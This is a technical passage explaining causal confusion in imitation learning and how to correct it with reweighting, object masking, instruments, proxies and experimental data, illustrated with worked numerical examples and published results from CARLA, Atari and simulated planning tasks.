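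In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action drawn on the screen, sampling by score also improved the final result, by about 40 per cent. Sampling by score from 70 per cent of the recordings beat sampling uniformly from all of them, so adding more recordings with the same skew would be a poor remedy. To save time, the researchers also tried updating scores only for the recorded steps just used in training, but this reached a slightly lower reward and took twice as many training steps.

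Gupta and colleagues tested how much the quality of the disagreement scores matters by training an ensemble of 3 networks and an ensemble of 10 on the same steps, with only one ensemble choosing them. Both ensembles learned faster when the larger one chose. The difference was smaller when both had first trained for longer on uniform samples. Better uncertainty estimates therefore help find useful steps sooner.

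The problem was also less common than these tasks suggest. Gupta and colleagues drew the previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games, and this kind of confusion occurred in only a few. They chose Enduro because it occurred there consistently. Offline reinforcement learning may be less prone to the problem than imitation because it also learns from recorded rewards.

### Weighting the frames that a shortcut gets wrong

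An engineer who already suspects that a policy relies wrongly on a particular input can train a small model on that input alone, then train the policy with more weight on the frames where the small model's predictions are wrong. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) does this for policies that copy past actions. A small network predicts the expert's action from earlier actions alone, and its squared error determines each frame's weight in behaviour cloning.

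They also give a rough condition for when copying wins. A policy that drives well rarely fits the expert's recordings perfectly. If copying fails in a smaller share of frames than that policy's error, training favours copying. In the earlier traffic-light example, copying is wrong in 1 frame out of 300, or 0.33 per cent. It therefore beats a good driving policy that is wrong in 1 per cent of frames. Giving the decisive frame a weight of 5 raises the copying error to

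5 / (299 + 5) = 1.6 per cent

and the good policy wins, provided its own mistakes are not concentrated in such frames.

The table shows the share of trips completed in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. DAgger had 120,000 answers from the expert, while the other methods had none.

| Policy | Speed reading available | No speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
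| Several frames, weighted by copying error | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Several frames, weighted by the policy's own error | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Several frames, DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When the policy was given a speed reading, reweighting only undid the harm caused by the extra frames. Reweighting added 11 points when the policy had no speed reading and needed those frames to estimate speed. Weighting frames by the policy's errors performed very badly, so the frames where the policy makes large errors are not necessarily the ones that break the correlation.

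Very large weights caused some cars to drift out of their lane, because the policy no longer learned ordinary driving properly. Wen and colleagues also warn about errors in the recorded actions, which the small network would fail to predict and the method would then emphasise. Genuine variation in the expert's behaviour causes the same trouble. Suppose a driver approaching an amber light brakes 30 per cent of the time for no recorded reason. The copying model expects the driver to carry on, so the braking frames get a weight of, say, 5. The policy then learns to brake with probability

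0.3 × 5 / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7) = 0.68

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) later found that reweighting only partly removes copying. It measured a network's squared error in recovering the previous action from each policy's internal features. The error was 0.0483 for the ordinary clone, 0.0504 for the reweighted one and 0.0750 for the paper's own method, so reweighting had removed little of the information about the previous action.

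### Hiding whole objects during training

If the engineer doesn't suspect a particular object, training can discourage reliance on any single one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO, which first trains a network to label the parts of each image with codes from a list of 512. Similar objects tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO hides each code with probability ½, so a whole object can disappear at once. Ordinary dropout hides units separately, so the remaining units can still reveal the object.

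On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2 to 105.6 per cent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. The median rose only from 44.1 to 51.2 per cent, so much of the gain in the mean came from a few games. Hiding random patches of the feature map, which needs no codes, reached a mean of 91.7 per cent and a median of 49.8 per cent. In CARLA, OREO raised the success rate on routes with one turn from 43 to 70 per cent.

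OREO applies only to images, and it does not identify which objects are causes. In Pong, it is as likely to hide the ball as the previous action. As with ordinary dropout, the trained policy can still use the shortcut. Hiding objects is therefore a sensible precaution when the data lacks cases that distinguish causes from shortcuts, but it doesn't replace those cases.

### When cloning works despite a hidden cause

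Neither reweighting nor hiding objects can supply what the expert saw but nobody recorded. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone videos of a motorway, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights. In a simplified version, the recorded situation, the tail light of the car in front and the driver's action each have two possible values. The light is on half the time in either situation. Each combination of situation and light has one right action, which the driver always takes, earning a reward of 1.

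Within each recorded situation, the driver takes each action half the time because the light is in each state half the time. A perfect clone reproduces that split by choosing at random, so it takes the right action half the time and scores 0.5. No other policy based on the drone data can do better, however many videos the engineer collects.

A causal graph can show in advance whether this problem arises. The engineer deletes the arrows that leave the action, then looks for a set of recorded inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a set exists, cloning the expert from those inputs gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's own driving. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee a policy that matches the expert. In the motorway example, no set of recorded inputs blocks the path from the action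 back to the tail light and on to the outcome. If the light influenced the driver but had no other effect on the outcome, cloning from positions and speeds would work.

A policy that imitates the expert well can do worse when given an extra input. In another simulated motorway task, the front car's tail light affects both the driver and a car on the left, while the weather affects the left car's braking and the outcome. Because either the light or the weather can make the left car brake, once a policy conditions on that braking, the light carries information about the weather, and so does the driver's action. A policy that used only the front car's speed almost exactly reproduced the expert's outcomes, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions. Adding the left car's braking increased the distance to 0.2937.

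If no set of inputs blocks the paths, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome may help. The engineer can look for a policy that gives this variable the same distribution it has in the recordings. In a simulated test with images of digits, this reduced the distance between the policy's outcomes and the expert's from 0.1900 to 0.0634. The method works only if the policy's effect on that variable can be computed from the recordings, which is not always possible.

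*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the graph test to several actions, working backwards from the last one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a later action in a sequence may fail to correct an earlier mistake because the policy lacks the hidden information. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) adds knowledge that some variables are independent only in certain circumstances.

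Checking every past input becomes impractical in runs of a thousand steps, so Tagor and colleagues check only a fixed number of recent steps. This is valid if older events have no lasting influence and the causal structure stays the same over time. Their new algorithms reached 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average, but the algorithms also trained by acting in the environment, so this result does not show how well they would do with recordings alone.

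### Using older history as an instrument

An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the policy's input, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the action only through that input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the older part of each recording as an instrument.

Take a pilot steering a drone in gusty wind. The recorded movement a(t) is the pilot's choice in state s(t) plus a push ε(t) from the wind:

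a(t) = π(s(t)) + ε(t)

Earlier gusts have already moved the drone. If they are still blowing, the drone's position is correlated with the present push, and an ordinary clone learns a mixture of the pilot's rule and the wind:

E[a(t) | s(t)] = π(s(t)) + E[ε(t) | s(t)]

Now suppose that the push averages zero and is independent of everything recorded up to k steps earlier. Call that older history h. Averaging over all cases with the same h gives

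E[a(t) | h] = E[π(s(t)) | h] + E[ε(t) | h] = E[π(s(t)) | h]

Because the wind's effect averages out, a program can search for a policy whose errors average to zero for every older history. Shao and colleagues use a version that also lets the policy infer from its history some of what the expert saw but the dataset omits.

Suppose the pilot corrects half of any drift, so π(s) = −0.5s. Let s have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.3 with the push and a covariance of 0.4 with an older position z. These numbers are made up. Then

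ordinary regression: −0.5 + 0.3 / 1 = −0.2

instrument: cov(a, z) / cov(s, z) = −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5

The ordinary clone corrects too little, while the instrument recovers the pilot's rule.

The method fails if a steady wind blows throughout the flight, because the older position is then correlated with the present push. If their covariance is 0.1, the estimate becomes (−0.2 + 0.1) / 0.4 = −0.25, hardly better than ordinary regression. An even older position is more plausibly independent of the push, but it is also less correlated with the present position. If cov(s, z) falls to 0.1, a remaining covariance of 0.02 with the push gives an estimate of (−0.05 + 0.02) / 0.1 = −0.3.

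The researchers tested their method in simulation, training on 40 recordings of 500 steps each. In an airline-pricing task with fluctuating costs as the hidden noise, ordinary cloning did little better than random, and their method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer and the instruments became weaker. They acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm how long the noise lasts, and that the method does not suit cases where the noise does more than add to the action, as is typical in healthcare. The method also fails if the expert acts on memory, like the driver who slows down because a child ran behind a van a while ago, since the older history then affects the action directly.

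*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for identifying a valid instrument when a confounder affects actions over several time steps. The test can reject an invalid instrument, but it depends on the assumptions of its causal model.

### Using noisy traces of a hidden cause

A hidden cause often leaves traces in the data, called proxies. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) use two proxies to correct for the hidden cause. In one example, the hidden cause is road friction, which affects how people drive but is not in the dataset. The proxies are a noisy measurement of wheel slip and the car's previous state.

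The aim is to find out how often drivers would brake if someone set their speed to a given value regardless of road conditions. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that half of all roads are slippery and that drivers at a certain high speed brake only on those. A slip warning comes on 80 per cent of the time on slippery roads and 20 per cent of the time on dry ones. Drivers avoid high speeds on slippery roads, so most recordings at that speed come from dry roads.

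| Cases | Slippery road (not recorded) | Warning on | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed now, high speed before | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| High speed now, lower speed before | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| All roads and speeds | 50% | 50% | To be calculated for the high speed |

Between the first two rows, warnings rise by 18 points and braking by 30. Across all roads the warning is on 50 per cent of the time, 6 points more than in the second row. If someone imposed the high speed, drivers would therefore brake in

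40 + 6 × 30 / 18 = 50 per cent

of cases. This is correct, because half of all roads are slippery, and the calculation never used the unrecorded column. With more than two road conditions, a matrix replaces the straight line:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

Here A is the action, s the imposed state, Z the previous state and W the noisy measurement.

The calculation requires that every speed occurs on every type of road, that both proxies carry enough information about the road, and that the warning depends only on the road. Suppose vibration makes the warning come on 10 percentage points more often at high speed, giving 36 and 54 per cent in the first two rows, while the overall figure stays near 50. The same calculation then gives 33 per cent instead of 50, and the error cannot be detected from the table.

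Bo and Ghassami use the result to build a policy that takes the expert's most common action in each state, averaged over the hidden conditions. The policy does not use the slip measurement while driving, so a change of sensor cannot affect its actions, but it also cannot brake more on slippery roads. They acknowledge that ordinary cloning from such measurements often works well if conditions stay the same.

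The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records with real vital signs and simulated treatment decisions, because the dataset did not include the clinicians' actions. The method made fewer errors than ordinary cloning when the mix of patients or the measurement noise changed. Since the researchers wrote the treatment rule themselves, the test does not show whether real clinicians' decisions meet the method's assumptions.

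### Deciding whether the recordings are enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that recorded data cannot be enough if two causal models fit them equally well and no single policy matches the expert under both. An engineer can turn this into a practical rule:

1. List the rival explanations and count the separate episodes in which they predict different actions. A long wait at a red light counts once, however many frames it contains.
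2. If there are such episodes and the data include everything relevant, use the recordings. Set some of the episodes aside for testing and give the others more weight in training.
3. If there are none, or a cause is missing, look for a suitable set of inputs, an instrument or a pair of proxies. Accept its assumptions only if knowledge of how the system works supports them, because a good fit to the recordings does not.
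4. If several explanations remain, check whether one policy would be acceptable under all of them. If not, a new query or experiment is unavoidable.

For the brake-light car, the 40 mismatched frames are enough to identify the right explanation at step 2. Without them, a cautious engineer might try a policy that brakes for either a pedestrian or the light, but the car would never move again after its first stop. The engineer could still rule out the wrong explanation, because it is common knowledge that drivers don't brake because of their own dashboard light. But the engineer can't tell from common knowledge whether drivers make room because a car signals early or because of a wave that nobody recorded. If the best plan depends on the answer and the data contain no valid instrument or proxies, the engineer has to randomise the signal.

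## Retraining on experimental data and checking the plans

After an experiment, the engineer has a large set of ordinary recordings and a small set of samples in which someone set a variable on purpose. If the engineer adds the new samples to the old file, the model may learn the experimenter's choices as though they were part of the system, and the old samples may outnumber the new ones so heavily that retraining changes almost nothing.

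### Recording which variable the engineer set

Suppose the engineer adds 100 frames to the 1,000 from the brake-light car, and in the new frames a coin toss sets the dashboard light. The driver has just braked in a fifth of them, as in the recordings. A forward model fitted to all 1,100 frames learns

p(light on | just braked) = (200 + 10) / (200 + 20) = 0.95

p(light on | not just braked) = (0 + 40) / (800 + 80) = 0.05

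Both figures are wrong, because the lamp always follows the pedal unless someone interferes. Giving the new frames more weight makes the error worse. If each counts ten times, the figures become 0.75 and 0.25.

The remedy is to store, with each sample, a list of the variables that the experimenter set. Cooper and Yoo (2013), in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, give the rule for using this list, and credit the essential ideas to a 1995 paper by Heckerman. The probability of a sample is a product with one factor for each variable, given its causes. If the experimenter set a variable, its own factor becomes 1. In logarithms, training maximises

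Σ over samples k, Σ over variables j not set in k, of log p(x_j | causes of x_j)

The coin-toss frames then don't affect the rule for the light, but they still count as evidence about the rule for braking, which was the purpose of the experiment.

*Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* (2013) uses the same sum for continuous measurements. If the experimenter set a variable in every sample, no data would remain to fit how that variable depends on its causes, so ordinary recordings are still necessary. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to neural networks. Its method also handles interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, such as asking a driver to leave larger gaps. It fits a separate network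 to that variable in that experiment and shares the other networks across all the data.

The record should include what the experimenter intended as well as what happened. Cooper and Yoo give the example of a patient who volunteers for a trial and then doesn't take the assigned drug. They treat the assignment as a separate variable, and an engineer can do the same with a command to signal that a safety system overrides.

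Cooper and Yoo tested their method on data from ALARM, a 37-variable model of problems during anaesthesia. They took pairs in which one variable affects the other and measured the average error in the predicted probabilities after someone sets a variable. The error was 0.047 with 500 recorded cases and 0.056 with 50 experimental ones. Combining the two sets reduced it to 0.013, lower than the 0.019 from 500 experimental cases alone. Only the experimental cases could show which variable affected the other, but the recorded cases helped to estimate how strongly. The test left out pairs with a common cause, for which recorded cases can mislead.

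### How much weight the experiments need

Now take 10,000 recorded frames and 100 in which a coin toss set the light. This time the camera misreads the road in 5 per cent of frames, so "brake for pedestrians" is wrong in 5 per cent of both sets. "Brake when the light is on" is wrong in 4 per cent of the recordings, as before, and in half of the experimental frames. If each experimental frame counts w times, the weighted errors are

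light rule: 400 + 50w

pedestrian rule: 500 + 5w

With w = 1, the totals are 450 and 505, so training favours the light rule even though the experiment refuted it. The order reverses when w exceeds 100/45, or about 2.2. With w = 10, the totals are 900 and 550.

A network can also use both features at once. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, analyse a linear model that estimates a quantity A from two noisy readings. One is a reading of A itself. The other is a reading of B, which follows A in the recordings but not in the experiments. Setting all the constants in their example to 1 gives these results for 10,000 recorded and 100 experimental samples:

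| Weight of each experimental sample | Experiments' share of the total weight | Reliance on the reading of A | Reliance on the reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Even when the two sets have equal weight, the model relies on B, because in the recordings the second reading helps average out the noise in the first.

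Sreekumar and Boddeti found the same pattern in a neural network trained on 39,600 ordinary samples and 400 experimental ones. Weighting the two sets equally raised its accuracy on experimental data from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary data from 99.97 to 93.2 per cent. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 60 per cent on the experimental data, so the unweighted network had learned almost nothing that still worked under the intervention. The weighted network lost accuracy on ordinary data because it gave up a cue that works there, which is not a fault in itself.

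They improved the score with the same 400 samples by using the record of what the experimenter had set. On those samples only, they penalised any dependence between the features the network had learned for A and those for B, because A and B are independent in the experiments. This scored an average of 78.4 per cent over five runs, compared with 70.2 per cent for equal weighting alone.

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early on, but that this influence fades if the network can fit all its training data. A weight multiplies an error, and by then the errors are very small. A network could memorise the 100 experimental frames and follow the light everywhere else.

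In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) use a simplified network to explain why re-weighting helps early in training. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart. With 10,000 common examples and 100 rare ones, that would be ten times as long. Suitable loss weights make the network learn both at roughly the same speed but don't change the solution it eventually reaches. The analysis covers rare classes, but the argument should also apply to rare experiments. The engineer can therefore hold back perhaps 30 of the 100 experimental frames and stop training when the error on those 30 stops falling. Byrd and Lipton report that a penalty on large network weights also restores some of the effect of re-weighting, while dropout does not.

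Very large weights make the result depend on a few samples. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 10,100 frames, it is about 6,050 when w = 10 and 396 when w = 100.

If the recordings omit a cause, no finite weight on the experimental samples fully corrects the model. In the game with the two boxes, experts win every time and random players win half the time. A model fitted to 10,000 expert games and 100 random ones predicts a win with probability 0.995. Weighting the two sets equally lowers this to 0.75, still far from 0.5. The engineer should therefore use the recordings at most as a starting point here and fit the final model to the experimental samples alone.

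A model that reads recent records before each prediction can also pick up the wrong correlation from those records. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models on a continual supply of newly generated simulated systems, with every training question about an intervention. Xun tested them on 50 other systems in which raising X raises Y, although a hidden confounder makes the two negatively correlated.

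A model given four ordinary records as input still got the direction backwards in 29 of the 50. A model given two ordinary and two experimental records got it backwards in 19, and one given only experimental records did so in 4, about as many as sampling noise would cause. When Xun removed the ordinary records from the second model's input without retraining it, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. The engineer should therefore check the model's input in use as well as its training data.

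### What causal structure adds

Madapathi tested whether a causal model is still useful when the actions in the data are already random. The test used seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. In about half of the 10,000 training steps for each system, the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. The causal model, AC-LSCM, has a small network for each variable and a learned graph of which variables feed into each network. An action replaces the network of the variable it sets. The three ordinary forward models used for comparison received the action as an extra input.

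The planner chose among six actions, or none, and had to keep a variable further down the causal chain below a limit. Madapathi scored each planner's rate of safety violations, v, as

(v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle)

The oracle plans with the true system, and the "none" planner assumes that actions change nothing. In one system, the oracle broke the limit in 3.7 per cent of episodes, the "none" planner in 37.7 per cent and the causal planner in 7.6 per cent. This gives the causal planner a score of 0.11, where lower is better.

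| Variables in the system | Variables set by each action | Causal model | Best ordinary model | Paired runs in which the causal model was safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8 of 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 13 of 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 5 of 6 |

The leads for single-variable actions could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. A model with a separate network for each variable can combine two effects it learned separately, while an ordinary model has to extrapolate.

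Much of the benefit is available without a causal model. The best ordinary models in the table used a simple addition to the planner, which predicts the next state with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues from the resulting state. With 10 variables and single-variable actions, this improved the Transformer's score from 0.45 to 0.36.

The same causal design did worse than the ordinary models when it had to learn its variables from the data, scoring 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20. Setting the third learned variable does not set the third real one, much as hiding one rotated input in MountainCar did not hide one real input. No planner came near the oracle. Even with the true graph, the causal model scored 0.24 and 0.34, because it still had to learn each effect from noisy data and start each prediction from a noisy observation.

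Madapathi also withdrew an earlier version's claim that the causal model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer. The earlier model had learned an empty graph in every run. The task tested only the direct effects of actions, and the unsafe actions used values outside the training range. Once the values were inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent.

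The new results come from a single author and from small synthetic systems with the same form as the causal model and no hidden confounders. This is the most favourable setting for the model, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform with camera data or in traffic.

### Retraining a model on its own actions

A planner's own runs also count as experimental data if its choices don't depend on anything missing from the model. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies how far such runs can repair a model trained to predict other agents.

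They first looked at self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew. Their example is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game. The other five have new correct settings each time, which are given to the expert but not to the model. After training on expert games, the model predicted that the lock would open as soon as it had flipped the last switches. Retraining on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened, reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because retraining didn't give it the five changing settings.

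The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened just 0.05 per cent of the locks. A model that learns the general task from recordings and then corrects its predicted results with real attempts may therefore need far less new data than one trained from scratch.

The second failure can occur even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would then pick two more diamonds and win. In effect, it chooses its first card as though a random player would choose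 the rest.

Retraining the model on the games it wins corrects this step by step. The model now wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy in any finite task of this kind, if the model sees the full state and starts with some chance of taking every action in every state.

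When the model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83. The mismatch between its predictions with and without the instruction to win fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit.

The condition about taking every action matters most for a planner. Swamy's robot never tried to merge, so it learned nothing about merging from retraining on its own encounters. The results must also be real, because if the model itself fills in whether the lock opened, retraining only repeats the delusion.

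### Checking the retrained model

The engineer first repeats the staged scenarios that the old model failed, along with the controls. Some of these tests should use new locations and different dummies, because a network trained on the original scenes may have memorised them.

The next step is to check plans unlike the training data, as Madapathi recommends. If the experiments varied the timing of the signal and the speed of the car separately, the engineer should also test an early signal at low speed. If the model predicts such combinations poorly, the planner can avoid them until there are data on them.

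A new correlate may also have replaced the old one. If the engineer masks the dashboard light, a network can still detect recent braking because the car's nose dips and shifts the horizon in the image. The experiment can also introduce its own correlate. If all 100 coin-toss frames come from a closed track, the network may learn to ignore the light there and follow it everywhere else.

To look for the first kind, the engineer can train a small model to predict the last action from each remaining input, then vary the inputs that predict it well and check whether the policy reacts to them more than it did before retraining. For the second kind, it helps to run the experiment in at least two places and keep all the data from one for testing.

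### When to stop

Another experiment is worth running if

number of future uses × expected gain per use > cost of the experiment

where the gain is the value of information, so it counts only improvements to the plan. Take the car that can edge into a gap, where success is worth 10, failure −50 and waiting 0. If the probability that drivers make room is 0.9, edging forward is worth 4. Suppose an experiment gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the car will wait if the answer is unfavourable. The expected result is then

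0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−50) = 7.6

The experiment therefore adds 3.6 per merge, or 3,600 if the car will face 1,000 such merges. This gain justifies the experiment if running it loses 1,000 in the same units.

What to do next depends on the answer:

- **Favourable.** The probability rises to 0.988. One unfavourable answer would only bring it back to 0.9, and the car would still edge forward, so a single further experiment is worth nothing. Two more could change the plan if both were unfavourable, but they add only about 0.4 per merge. That is 400 in total against a cost of 2,000, so the engineer should stop. For a fleet that will make 10,000 merges, the gain is about 4,000 and the two experiments are worth running.
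- **Unfavourable.** The probability falls to 0.5 and the car waits. One more experiment adds 2 per merge, or 2,000 in total, so the engineer should run it.

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and a failed check suggests that they are wrong or that the hypothesis set lacks the true explanation. The engineer should then revise the set before using the rule. The drawbacks counted against an experiment must also include any risk to other people, and some probes are unacceptable however large the gain. If the next experiment's drawbacks are too great while the evidence is still evenly split, the car should keep waiting.
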